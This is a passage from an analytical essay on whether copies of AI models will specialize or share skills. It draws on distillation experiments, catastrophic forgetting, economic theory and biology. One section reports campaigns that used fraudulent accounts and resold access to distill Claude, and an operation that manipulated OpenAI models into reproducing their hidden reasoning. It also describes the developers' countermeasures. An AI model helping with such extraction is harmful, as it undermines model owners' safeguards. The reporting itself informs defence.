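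The student beat the best teacher on five of the seven and nearly matched it on software faults. But it gained only about a third of the web-search teacher's advantage. Its creative writing score also fell from 90.1 to 86.2, so combining the specialists did some damage.

NVIDIA's results for Nemotron 3 Ultra vary even more. The last column gives the share of the gap between the original student and the teacher that distillation closed.

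| Task | Student before | Teacher | Student after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working through a command line | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88% |
| Office work | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 86% |
| Finding obscure facts on the web | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67% |
| Programming problems | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 32% |
| Expert exam questions | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17% |

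The student did better than its command-line teacher partly because it was stronger on data science tasks. NVIDIA suspects that what it learned from the office-work teacher helped with those tasks.

The expert exam questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that covers many academic subjects. NVIDIA thinks the student learned so little here because a teacher can only score what the student writes. The scores make the student take the right approach more often if it already does so some of the time, but the teacher has nothing to reward if the student almost never does. The student's answers may also be so unlike the teacher's that the scores become unreliable.

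An experiment supports part of this explanation. Before distillation, NVIDIA briefly trained the student on examples from the teachers' training data, so that its answers would look more like theirs. The student then scored 46.7 on office work, compared with 35.3 without this preparation. On the expert exam, preparation made almost no difference, with scores of 26.7 and 26.3. NVIDIA concludes that the student lacked abilities the teacher had acquired through much more extensive training.

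That teacher had acquired many of those abilities from a different company's model. NVIDIA made it by training its own student on solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then applying some reinforcement learning. The student's score on the exam rose from 25.6 to 32.1, close to DeepSeek's 34.5. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, it rose from 84.5 to 92.5, above DeepSeek's 88.0. The two models have different designs, so NVIDIA could not have averaged their weights.

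Premise 3 therefore does not require a common ancestor if the developer is willing to train. However, the teacher's training took 40 billion tokens of example answers, which is much more work than copying a file. NVIDIA's model also learned things from worked solutions that it did not learn from having its own answers scored.

### Specialists that have grown apart

Even specialists made from the same base model can be hard to combine if they have changed a lot since. *Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied six specialists at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, each with extensive training of its own. It measured how much of the specialists' average improvement over the base model each method of combining them preserved.

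The best weight merge preserved 42.3%. Plain distillation from several teachers did worse, at 30.0%, and left the model 3.6 points below where it had started on business tasks that required tools. The best earlier refinement of distillation reached 79.8%. Liang and his co-authors reached 97.0% by changing several things:

- They started from the average of the original model and all six specialists. This average was a poor final model, but it was more likely to consider the same next tokens as the teachers, so their scores were more useful.
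- They chose questions that the specialist could answer and the original model could not.
- They gave every teacher equal influence, so that a teacher whose field called for long answers did not dominate the training.
- They used a frozen copy of the starting model as an extra teacher to limit how far the student drifted.
- They finished with a short round of training on the abilities that still lagged behind.

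The final model averaged 73.57 across the six fields, compared with 73.67 for the specialists. It scored 1.1% below the specialist in its worst field and 2.1% above in its best. With this average loss, specialist copies in the earlier example would be worthwhile only if each spent less than about 14 hours on coordination, compared with 180 for Cohere's merge. But a company that needed the skill NVIDIA had trouble transferring would lose 17% on the expert exam, which would raise the limit to about 1,700 hours. So whether a specialist is worth keeping can depend heavily on the skill and the method.

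### Using the skills together

The tests so far mostly cover the kinds of task the teachers taught. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked at other kinds of task in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*.

They first trained a small model, which they could control completely, on arithmetic word problems that took 2 to 10 steps. They then made a teacher by training a copy on problems of 11 to 14 steps. A student distilled from the teacher on the same problems gained 93% to 96% of the teacher's improvement. On problems of 15 to 17 steps, which neither had practised, the student gained only 76% to 86% as much as the teacher. The student had learned to do what the teacher did on familiar problems, but had not fully acquired whatever let the teacher handle longer ones.

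A larger language model, Qwen3-8B, showed a similar pattern. Across several mathematics experiments, students reached 96% to 103% of their teachers' scores on the familiar kind of problem, but on harder competition problems they did 2% to 16% worse than before the training. Even when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, a larger model that was also good at the hard problems, the student ended up 3.7% below its original level on them.

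They also tested tasks that need two skills at once. One student learned coding and the handling of long documents from separate teachers. It improved at both, but on tasks that involved a large body of code, it did about as well as it had before training. Across three such combinations, students scored 18% to 24% below the best teacher. Part of that gap may be because the teachers were stronger, since they came from outside the student's own line of training. That doesn't as easily explain why the student failed to improve on long coding tasks.

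A model can score well in economics and in physics without being any better at questions that need both. This is a problem for the more ambitious hopes about joining minds, such as Sotala and Valpola's combined economist and physicist, who was supposed to notice links between the two fields. A pair of specialists would also have trouble with those questions, so this does not automatically favour keeping the two separate.

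The training data in these experiments was also much narrower than a leading laboratory would use. When the researchers combined a stronger teacher with broader data, the losses on unfamiliar problems disappeared. Laboratories can therefore probably avoid much of this damage if they know which abilities to include.

### Specialization as a temporary stage

The specialists in this recipe have different skills. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes five made from one vision and language model, in fields that included science, reading text in images and operating computer screens. Each was the best of the five in its own field and behind the others elsewhere. But the specialists are used mainly to teach a student model. The recipe in *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) likewise trains one specialist for each category of task, and only the student goes into use.

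As at Cohere, separate training lets each team choose its own methods and work at its own pace. It can also avoid the choice in the von Neumann example between twelve quick specialists and one slow generalist, because twelve copies can study in parallel and then teach one model what they have learned. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a Korean model that came from twelve specialists.

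A model can gain several specialists' skills with little additional training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA combined specialists into a later model in 70 training steps, split into two stages, with about 56,000 prompts in total. However, NVIDIA had already trained the teachers, and it needed a large cluster of computers to run them alongside the student.

After the first distillation of Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA made new specialists from the improved student, trained them further, and distilled those too. Specialization can therefore be a permanent part of how a company develops its models even if none of its products is a specialist. Rosen's explanation for human specialists no longer fits well here, because a laboratory's specialists need to stay separate only while they learn.

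### Learning from deployment

Pooled learning can also use the experience that copies gather while they work. The copies may do different jobs, but their skills become the same again whenever the company replaces them all with a version trained on their combined records.

Pooled learning helps most with rare problems. Suppose a fault occurs in one of every 10,000 plumbing jobs. A plumber who does five jobs a day would see it about once every 2,000 working days. If 1,000 copies of a model each do five jobs a day, one of them sees it every two days on average, and every copy can benefit from that experience after the next update.

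Some coding assistants learn from deployment, as Tesla's driving software does. In a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, the computer scientist Khurram Javed cites two models from the code editor company Cursor: Tab, which suggests what a programmer might type next, and Composer, which handles larger coding tasks. As Javed understands it, Cursor collects data from thousands or even millions of users, then updates the model on a large batch of it.

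Javed thinks this is an inefficient way to learn. Someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else whose data is in the batch, and would rather teach their own version. If companies gave each customer their own version, the models would start to differ again. Pooling gives all the copies the same broad experience, but it may dilute a lesson that matters to only one user.

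In the interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence, compares a future superintelligence to a very capable 15-year-old. It would not know how to do every job when released, but it could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. His interviewer, Patel, replies that copies of one model could learn all the jobs in the economy at the same time and combine what they learned. Patel thinks the resulting single model, able to do every job, would amount to superintelligence even if the AI never improved its own design.

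The distillation results make this more plausible than the ease of copying alone does. Laboratories have combined the skills of a dozen specialists with small average losses. But they chose the fields in advance, had plenty of problems to practise on, and could usually check the answers. An ordinary job often provides much less feedback. An AI that gives a manager bad advice, for example, may not receive evidence of the mistake for years, if at all.

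### Catastrophic forgetting

A model that learns one thing after another can lose its earlier skills, sometimes very quickly. AI researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it is a risk for a single model trained on twelve fields in turn.

A model with two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose its output is

w_1 × a + w_2 × b,

where *a* and *b* are its two inputs. It has learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using weights of 1 and 1. Now someone trains it to answer 0 when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Only the first weight affects the new answer, so training lowers that weight to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The new answer is right, but the old one has dropped from 2 to 1.

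The model could have learned both tasks, since weights of 0 and 2 would give both correct answers and training on the two examples together would find them. It forgets here because it practises only the new task, and nothing in that training raises the second weight to make up for the change in the first.

Laboratories see the same thing on a much larger scale. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a Chinese language model, describes training in stages with different aims, where later stages gradually weakened skills learned earlier. During distillation of Nemotron 3.5 Super, some scores peaked within a few steps and then declined.

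Developers have several ways to limit the damage:

- **Practising old tasks along with new ones.** This is the equivalent of training on both examples above. When Wang and his co-authors had the Qwen student rehearse its original behaviour during distillation, scores rose on five of eight unfamiliar benchmarks, with only a small loss on the familiar ones.
- **Keeping an old version as a teacher.** The GLM-5 developers saved copies of the model from earlier stages and distilled them into the final one to recover what it had lost. NVIDIA sent 5% to 10% of its prompts to a frozen copy of the student, which pulled the student back when it began to drift.
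- **Changing the order of training.** NVIDIA first taught Nemotron 3.5 Super the skills that improved fastest and were most likely to decline later. It then switched to slower skills and used the frozen copy to protect the earlier ones.
- **Using distillation in place of reinforcement learning.** In the Qwen experiments, specialists trained by reinforcement learning lost an average of 11.4 points on harder mathematics. Students distilled from them lost 8.6.

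These methods reduce forgetting but don't eliminate it, and most require the developer to know what the model should remember. They suit a company that updates its model every few weeks and can test each version before releasing it. They are less suitable for a single AI that has to learn from each event as it happens.

Javed describes that as the harder case. If a developer updates a whole model on one new example, the update can damage much of what the model had already learned. Averaging over a large batch of users' data makes such damage less likely, which is another reason for Cursor to pool its users' experience.

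Rich Sutton, who wrote about the "bitter lesson" and founded the company Oak Lab with Javed, says in the same interview that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable". The proposed cure has two parts. First, each weight gets its own step size, which controls how far one example can move it, and the model learns these step sizes as it goes. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. Second, in a method Sutton and colleagues call continual backprop, the training program keeps adding units with random weights, and training determines which are useful.

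The two-weight model shows why both parts might be needed. Very small step sizes would protect the old answer but also stop the model from learning the new one. Suppose instead that the program adds a third unit that happens to be active only in the new situation. Giving it a weight of −1 makes the new answer 1 − 1 = 0 and leaves the old answer at 2. In a real network, the difficulty is finding such a unit among many random ones.

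Sutton hopes to combine the two parts in the next couple of years, so "curable" is a forecast about methods that no one has yet shown to work at the scale of a leading language model. Javed also thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch, rather than apply the methods to an existing one, so that it could learn its step sizes along with everything else.

A cure would help a single AI keep many skills, but Sutton and Javed's reason for wanting one is also partly a reason to specialize. They argue that the world is vastly more complicated than any mind, so every mind has to rely on rough approximations and keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in. Two copies working in different places would then have reason to learn different things. Pooling could give each copy some of the other's knowledge, but if Sutton and Javed are right, no single set of weights could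 be the best fit for every place.

### Skills written down as text

A model can also pick up a skill without any change to its weights. A company might write a text file that explains how to close its accounts each month, with the order of the steps, the common mistakes and a worked example. Any capable model can then load the file into its context. Since the weights stay fixed, the model keeps its existing skills, and the company can correct a mistake in the instructions by editing the file.

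A file like this works with models from different companies, even if their weights are unrelated, and requires no further training. It resembles a human manual, except that an AI can read it in moments and follow it at once. However, the model has to read it again for every job. If the file is 2,000 tokens long and a company has a million jobs that use it, its models will process two billion tokens of instructions. At some point it may be cheaper to train the skill into the weights.

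Text is also a poor way to convey some skills. Sequoia's interviewer suggested that weights could hold the skills everyone needs while context holds what is particular to each user. Javed agreed that both have a place but thought that weights would still have to change. He gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They cannot walk at first, but they can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. On the first day, a page of instructions would tell them what to do, but they would still need the years of practice.

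## Knowledge that does not transfer: local facts and owned experience

Premise 4 of the argument is that whoever wants to combine AI skills can get them. Sometimes they can't, because the knowledge is local and was never recorded where another AI could find it. For example, a plumbing firm's AI may learn that the shut-off valve in one house sticks. In other cases, the owner refuses to share knowledge that would be easy to copy. The same firm's trained weights would fit on a hard drive, but the firm does not want a competitor to have them.

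### Facts about particular times and places

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the necessary knowledge is spread across millions of people. He accepted that a panel of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was more interested in what people know about their own surroundings, such as that a machine is idle or a cargo ship is about to leave half empty. A shipper can make a living from knowing about half-empty ships, though each such fact is useless once the ship has sailed.

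These facts change constantly, so somebody has to act on them quickly. Statistics also omit them, because they lump together goods that differ in location and quality. A report that a region has 500 tonnes of spare steel does not help a builder who needs one size of beam by Thursday. Hayek concluded that a planner would have to leave many decisions to the "man on the spot".

Prices pass on a little of what local people know. If a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and buyers use less tin without needing to know what happened.

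Computers have weakened part of this argument since 1945. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, compare a shopkeeper who knows that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream with Walmart, which analyses detailed till records. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, so headquarters could see sales of each item as they happened.

A fact that a company has recorded can still go out of date before its AIs learn it. Suppose that facts of a certain kind last for an average time τ and are equally likely to change at any moment. If the company trains the current facts into its model once every period T, the average share that is still true between one update and the next is

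(τ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/τ)).

| Average life of a fact | Update every four weeks | Update every day | Update every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 4% | 63% | 98% |
| 30 days | 65% | 98% | over 99% |
| 1 year | 96% | over 99% | over 99% |

Monthly training would therefore work well for building regulations but badly for space on cargo ships. The company can keep short-lived facts in a database that every copy consults, instead of training them into the weights, which removes most of the delay. A person or sensor still has to record each fact.

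Local facts of this kind are a weak reason for AIs to have different skills. A copy that handles shipping in Rotterdam could take over from one in Singapore after reading its notes. But Hayek also pointed out that people spend much of their working lives learning particular jobs after finishing their theoretical training, and notes may not capture all of that experience.

### Know-how that people cannot put into words

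The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi studied the knowledge that people leave unwritten. In *Tacit Knowing* (1962), he observed that cyclists know how to keep their balance but usually cannot say how. Medical students can read lists of symptoms, but they have to practise at the bedside before they can recognize a disease. A teacher can give instructions and point to examples, but the pupil has to discover the rest.

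Faces are another of his examples. British police had a file of 550 facial features that witnesses could combine into a likeness, but the likeness was still only one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of a suspected accomplice, he hesitated, and he recognized the man only after watching a film of him walking.

This last case suggests how an AI could learn tacit knowledge from people. Fuchs might not have been able to describe the man's walk, but the film had recorded it. A neural network can likewise train on recordings of experts at work without anyone turning the skill into rules. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig report that AI systems already pick up experts' methods from transcripts and from records of where the experts looked. However, the recording has to include whatever the expert relies on. A doctor who taps a patient's chest hears the sound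 and feels it through the fingers, so a video would miss what the doctor feels.

An AI's owner can copy its tacit skills without anyone having to explain them, so tacit knowledge is a much smaller obstacle to sharing skills between copies than between people. It remains an obstacle between models of different designs. A student model that learns by distillation, like Polanyi's pupil, sees what the teacher does and has to work out how to do the same.

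### Who should control what an AI has learned

If a company can record what its local managers know, it has less reason to leave decisions to them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig analyse this with a model of a headquarters and two managers, who might run cafés in a franchise. Each café needs physical assets, such as a shop and ovens. Events happen in this order:

1. The three parties agree on who owns the assets. Either the headquarters owns both cafés, or each manager owns one.
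2. Each party decides how much effort to invest, for example in learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. No contract can specify this effort in advance.
3. The cafés make money, and the parties divide it.

The model divides the money by a rule called the Shapley value. The three parties can join the business one at a time in six possible orders, and each party receives the average, across those orders, of what it adds when it joins. The managers cannot do business with each other unless the headquarters has joined too.

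In three of the six orders, a manager joins before the headquarters and adds only what that manager could earn alone. In one order, the manager joins when only the headquarters is there, and in the other two the manager completes the group. A manager's reward for a little more effort is therefore

(1/2) × gain alone + (1/6) × gain with headquarters + (1/3) × gain with everyone.

The last term is the same whoever owns the cafés. To compare the other two, let *v* be what the extra effort adds when a manager and the headquarters run one café. If the headquarters directs the assets of both cafés, the effort adds λ*v*, where λ is at least 1. A manager who owns a café but works alone gets a share α of *v*.

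When the headquarters owns everything, a manager alone has no café and earns nothing, so these two terms come to λ*v*/6. When managers own their cafés, the terms come to *v*/6 + α*v*/2. Central ownership gives managers the stronger incentive if

λ > 1 + 3α.

Suppose a manager alone could get a fifth of the value (α = 0.2). Central ownership is then better if coordination makes effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. It can be better even below that threshold, because the headquarters always has more reason to invest when it owns the cafés.

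Hayek's argument changes this result. Suppose a café is useless without its manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood, and nobody can take this knowledge from the manager. If a headquarters owns both cafés but only one manager cooperates, it can run only that manager's café, so it gains nothing from coordination and λ no longer affects the comparison. Managers now have an incentive of *v*/6 under central ownership and *v*/6 + α*v*/2 if they own their cafés. The headquarters has the same incentive either way, so local ownership is better.

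If AI can record the manager's knowledge, the headquarters can own that knowledge along with the ovens, and the original condition, λ > 1 + 3α, applies again.

The headquarters also has to be able to use all this information. With N cafés, of which it can handle only K, the condition for central ownership becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α × (N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, coordination would have to make effort about 12 times as valuable if the headquarters could handle 10 cafés, 2.4 times if it could handle 50, and 1.2 times if it could handle all of them. The figure of 12 is high partly because, in the model, a centrally owned café has no value in these pairings if the headquarters cannot handle it. If such a café kept its ordinary value without coordination, the figure would be about 3. Either way, an AI that lets the headquarters handle more cafés strengthens the case for central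 ownership.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. They find signs of this in American retail. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies was already using a computer system at its headquarters to tell stores when to mix dough and hand out free samples. The four largest retailers' share of sales has risen from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Much of that growth happened well before today's AI, and it could have other causes, such as cheaper transport. The growth is better evidence that information technology can support central control than that AI will increase it.

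Several things could reverse the model's result. Some knowledge, particularly about rare situations, may remain impossible to record. Managers may do nearly as well alone as with the headquarters, or coordination may bring little benefit. The law may require a local doctor or pilot to make certain decisions. An AI could also give every café manager the expertise of the headquarters, and the managers might then be able to run their cafés without the headquarters.

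The case for local ownership also depends on managers working harder when they have a stake in the business. Copies of an AI that already share the owner's aims would not need that incentive. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think separate AI agents may still need some control over assets, since no contract can cover every situation.

In the model, all the parties first agree on who should own what. Rival companies usually have no such agreement. AI makes a worker's knowledge easier to move, but it also turns that knowledge into a file that one company can own and keep from the others.

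### Sutskever and Patel on niches

In Patel's November 2025 interview with Sutskever, the two discussed whether rivals would end up with different knowledge. Patel asked why the first company to build an AI that could learn on the job would not get all the benefits, since its model would be collecting skills from all over the economy.

Sutskever answered that when one AI company has made an advance, others have scrambled to produce something similar, and their competition has pushed prices down. He expected this to happen again, with companies competing by specializing. One company's AI might be much better at some complicated area of business, and another's might be very good at litigation. "Competition loves specialization," he said, adding that evolution has the same tendency.

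Patel asked whether this contradicted the idea of an AI that can learn anything a person can. Sutskever agreed that the AI could learn the other fields, but said that each company would have put a great deal of computation and experience into becoming phenomenally good at its own field. Another company would see that and decide not to start learning the same things.

Patel replied that this would require many companies to get such a learner at about the same time, so that they could branch out in different directions. If one company got there first, he argued, it could put an instance of its AI into every job in the economy and have each instance learn its job. Sutskever called this "a valid argument" but said he had a strong intuition that things would not go that way, and that practice would differ from theory here. He did not say which step of the argument would fail.

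The niches Sutskever describes depend on the cost of learning. Copying removes that cost only within a company, because a rival without access to the weights has to pay for the training again. Companies therefore have a reason to specialize similar to the one Rosen gives for workers.

A rival will enter a field if the profit it expects there is greater than the cost of learning it:

annual profit after entry × years > cost of learning.

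Suppose training an AI to the highest standard in litigation costs $2 billion. A company alone in the field earns $1 billion a year for five years, so it more than recovers its investment. If a second company entered, competition might reduce each company's profit to $200 million a year. The second company would earn $1 billion in five years, half of what it spent on training, so it would do better to train an AI in another field.

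Sutskever is right, then, only if three conditions hold. Reaching the top of a field must still take a lot of resources, even for an AI that learns quickly. Rivals must have no easy way to get what the first company learned. And several companies must have capable learners before one of them has taken most of the fields. Sutskever expects the last condition to hold. Elsewhere in the interview he says that several very powerful AIs will probably appear at roughly the same time, and that the first success would at least show other companies that a different approach is possible.

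The calculation doesn't apply to Patel's company, because it would enter each field before any rival had learned anything that it would have to repeat. It would need enough of a head start to cover most fields, and enough computers to run all the instances. Running enough instances is probably the lesser problem, given the earlier estimate that GPT-5's output in 2025 was equivalent to millions of workers. The company would still own all of the learning if it kept a separate specialist for each job instead of combining everything in one model.

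But an AI cannot learn a job at a bank or hospital unless that customer gives it access, and the AI company cannot pool what the instance learns unless the customer agrees to that too.

### Secret weights and private data

A customer who uses an AI model over the internet normally sends a question to the developer's computers and gets back an answer. The model's weights never leave those computers, so the customer can use the skill but not copy it. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can then copy or fine-tune the model within the terms of its licence.

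Owners can protect data in much the same way. A hospital might let an AI read patients' records to help with treatment, but forbid the AI company by contract to train on them.

*What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that proprietary data and industry-specific knowledge will become more important as labour becomes easier to copy, because they will be a firm's main protection when its competitors can all copy excellent workers. General Motors can hire as many of Tesla's engineers as it likes or, in the imagined future, copy AIs with equivalent skills. But it cannot get Tesla's driving model, or the millions of hours of driving data behind it, without stealing them.

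This point from Patel's own essay helps Sutskever's side. A carmaker whose data keeps it in business has good reason not to let an AI company's instance learn from that data and carry the lessons to other carmakers. A small firm that needs the best available AI may have less choice and might accept worse terms, much as people now give their data to online services.

Owning data protects a company less if a rival can make its own. A company that wants to solve mathematics problems can generate new ones and check the answers by computer, but a company that wants to know how a drug affected patients over ten years has to get existing records or wait ten years for new ones.

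### Learning from a rival's answers

A company that sells an AI's skill has to let customers see what the AI can do. Since a student model can learn from a teacher's answers, every answer is also possible training material for a competitor. NVIDIA openly trained a teacher model on solutions from DeepSeek's model. American developers say that several Chinese companies have trained on their models' answers without permission.

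In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the companies got around this through services that resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and when Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

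The companies allegedly sought particular skills, mainly coding, tool use and multi-step reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer and grade answers, which is useful for reinforcement learning. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

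Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and other technical records, and that it is highly confident of the results. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusations.

The reported numbers grew during the year. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, lists unauthorized distillation among the misuse the company had disrupted since December 2025. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) puts the report's figures at five campaigns and nearly 200 million exchanges, 151 million of which Anthropic attributes to Alibaba.

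These quantities are large enough to matter. If an exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, 16 million exchanges would contain 16 billion tokens, and 200 million would contain 200 billion. By comparison, NVIDIA used 40 billion tokens of example answers to bring its teacher model close to DeepSeek's model on the expert exam.

American security agencies have gone further than the companies. In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI name six companies and call distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies say it lets the six develop models much faster and at lower cost. However, some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after the first versions of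 R1 and V3.

It is also unclear how much the accused companies gained from distillation. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), the disclosures do not measure this for China's AI sector as a whole. Both the accusers and those who reject the accusations have a commercial or political interest in the answer. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that distillation is common across the industry and that Anthropic wants to hold back competitors. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but objects to companies using it on a competitor's model without permission.

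Even a model's developer can find it hard to tell whether someone has distilled it. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to know whether Moonshot had used OpenAI's models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation*). By the end of September, OpenAI was accusing people associated with Moonshot of taking part in a distillation campaign, but it offered no hard evidence of the connection (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*).

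That campaign targeted the internal record of reasoning that OpenAI's models keep as they work through a task. OpenAI does not show customers the full record, which can teach a student model far more than the final answer does. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, the operators manipulated their exchanges to make the models reproduce the hidden reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into a database.

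Developers are trying to make distillation harder without driving away customers. Anthropic has built programs that look for suspicious patterns, such as tens of thousands of similar questions from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It also checks the identity of some users more strictly and shares technical clues with other laboratories. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly changing the answers sent to suspected distillers so that the answers are less useful for training. This could harm an innocent customer who asks a lot of similar questions.

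None of these measures stops a company from buying other people's conversations with a model. In *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, Martindale (2026) considers this harder to prevent than direct attacks. The original customers may have used the model normally, so their accounts would give the developer little reason for suspicion.

Distillation from answers gives a rival only part of what a model's owner has. A legal model's answers can reveal how it constructs an argument, but most of its training documents will never appear in them. The rival also cannot start learning a skill until the owner makes it available.

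Even so, distillation could eliminate the niches in the litigation example. If a rival could cut its training cost from $2 billion to $500 million by learning from the first company's answers, its expected $1 billion in profit would make entry worthwhile. The first company would then also earn only $200 million a year, too little to recover its own $2 billion. If it expected this, it might never train the litigation model, or it might use the model only for its own cases. Competitors could then read its court filings but could not query the model millions of times.

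## Reasons to specialize that free transfer of skills leaves in place

Premise 5 of the argument is that no other reason to specialize is strong enough to replace the effort of learning. To test it, suppose that every obstacle described so far has disappeared, so any AI can copy any skill effortlessly and one model can hold all of them without getting worse at any. Human cells are in a similar position. Nearly all of them carry the same genome, so even a nerve cell has the genes for making liver enzymes, but they still do different jobs, usually for life.

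### Why cells with the same genes differ

Some jobs interfere with each other. Cyanobacteria are bacteria that photosynthesize, and many also fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen from the air into a form cells can use. But the oxygen from photosynthesis disables the enzyme that fixes nitrogen. *Advantages of the division of labour for the long-term population dynamics* describes how different species avoid this problem. In some, certain cells grow a thick wall and do nothing but fix nitrogen for the rest of their lives. In others, every cell does both jobs but at different times, following the day-night cycle.

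*The Order of Trait Emergence in the Evolution of Cyanobacterial Multicellularity* argues that taking turns probably came before the division between kinds of cell. The paper also conjectures that this division needed no new genes, only changes in when each cell used the genes it already had.

Two jobs can be incompatible for a single copy of an AI. A copy that has read one bidder's secret offer should not advise a rival bidder, and a copy that has spent hours defending a design may be bad at finding its faults. The owner can solve both problems by starting a fresh copy with the same weights, so these conflicts require separate roles but not separate skills.

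Cells may also divide jobs that they could combine, because concentrating on one brings a disproportionate gain. Adam Smith said this about workers' dexterity, and Kramer and Kümmerli (2021), in *Losing out to improve group fitness*, point out that the idea turned out to apply to biology as well. Cooper, Frost and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of division of labour in structured and unstructured groups*, call these accelerating returns. Suppose that a cell putting a share *x* of its effort into a task produces

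x^a

units of it. Two generalist cells that split their effort equally then make 2 × 0.5^a units for each of two tasks, while two specialists make one unit for each.

| Value of *a* | Output on each task, two generalists | Output on each task, two specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |

Specialists do better only if *a* is greater than 1. In cells, *a* can exceed 1 for reasons unrelated to learning. A half-finished wall around a cyanobacterium would still let in oxygen, so half the effort would provide much less than half the protection.

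Accelerating returns are only one of three routes to division of labour in Cooper and his co-authors' model. The second is that some individuals may be better placed for a job from the start. The third is that two individuals may benefit if both specialize, even though neither would benefit from specializing alone. This third route can favour specialization even when it makes each individual perform worse.

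These theories explain why cells share out work, but a cell could still specialize for a while and then change back. *Differences in Cell Division Rates Drive the Evolution of Terminal Differentiation* (Matias Rodrigues, Rankin and colleagues, 2012) simulated cells modelled on cyanobacteria to find out when specialization becomes permanent. The most important factor was a difference in how fast the two kinds of cell divide. The faster kind became the germ line, which produces the next generation, and the slower kind lost the ability to turn back into it.

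Evolution can also remove abilities that a group no longer needs every member to have. Goldsby, Dornhaus and colleagues (2012), in *Task-switching costs promote the evolution of division of labor*, studied populations of self-copying computer programs. When the penalty for switching tasks was large enough, the programs evolved to divide the work, and in many cases they could no longer do the tasks on their own.

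Unlike cells and evolving programs, AI copies do not produce the next generation. Their owner makes new copies from a stored file, which keeps every skill whatever the existing copies have been doing. A copy that has spent a month on tax returns can become a generalist again once someone clears its context. Biology is therefore good evidence that identical workers can benefit from different roles, but the biological reasons for making those roles permanent mostly don't apply to AI.

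Patel points out that cells carry DNA they never use because storing it takes few resources. *What fully automated firms will look like* also mentions bacteria as an exception. They compete by dividing quickly, and longer DNA takes longer to copy, so they are under pressure to keep it short. Similarly, the makers of a model that has to fit on a phone may leave out skills that its users rarely need.

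### Identical workers in different roles

Ants provide a cleaner test of whether workers specialize because it makes them more skilled. In *Specialization Does Not Predict Individual Efficiency in an Ant*, Dornhaus (2008) timed ants at four jobs: collecting honey, collecting protein, gathering nest material and carrying the young to a new nest. Ants that specialized in a job were no more efficient at it than ants that spread their time over several.

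Specializing can still save the time lost in switching tasks. *Task switching is associated with temporal delays in Temnothorax rugatulus ants* reports such delays in ants. In the simulations of *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, workers that began identical evolved into specialists when each change of task left them idle for a while. Similarly, in *Evolution of Self-Organized Task Specialization in Robot Swarms* (Ferrante, Turgut and colleagues, 2015), groups of identical robots evolved to split a job into two stages, done by different robots, when features of their surroundings let them reduce the overhead of switching by doing so.

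Another benefit of specializing is that necessary work is less often left unattended. TheScienceBreaker's *Emergent division of labor among clonal ants* describes experiments with nearly identical ants, in which division of labour emerged even in very small groups. Small colonies often left their young unattended, but larger ones almost never did.

For an AI copy, the equivalent of walking to another part of the nest is loading a new case. Suppose that ten copies are working on ten lawsuits, each with ten steps. Reading a lawsuit's file takes 100,000 tokens, and each step takes another 20,000. If each copy stays with one lawsuit, the work takes

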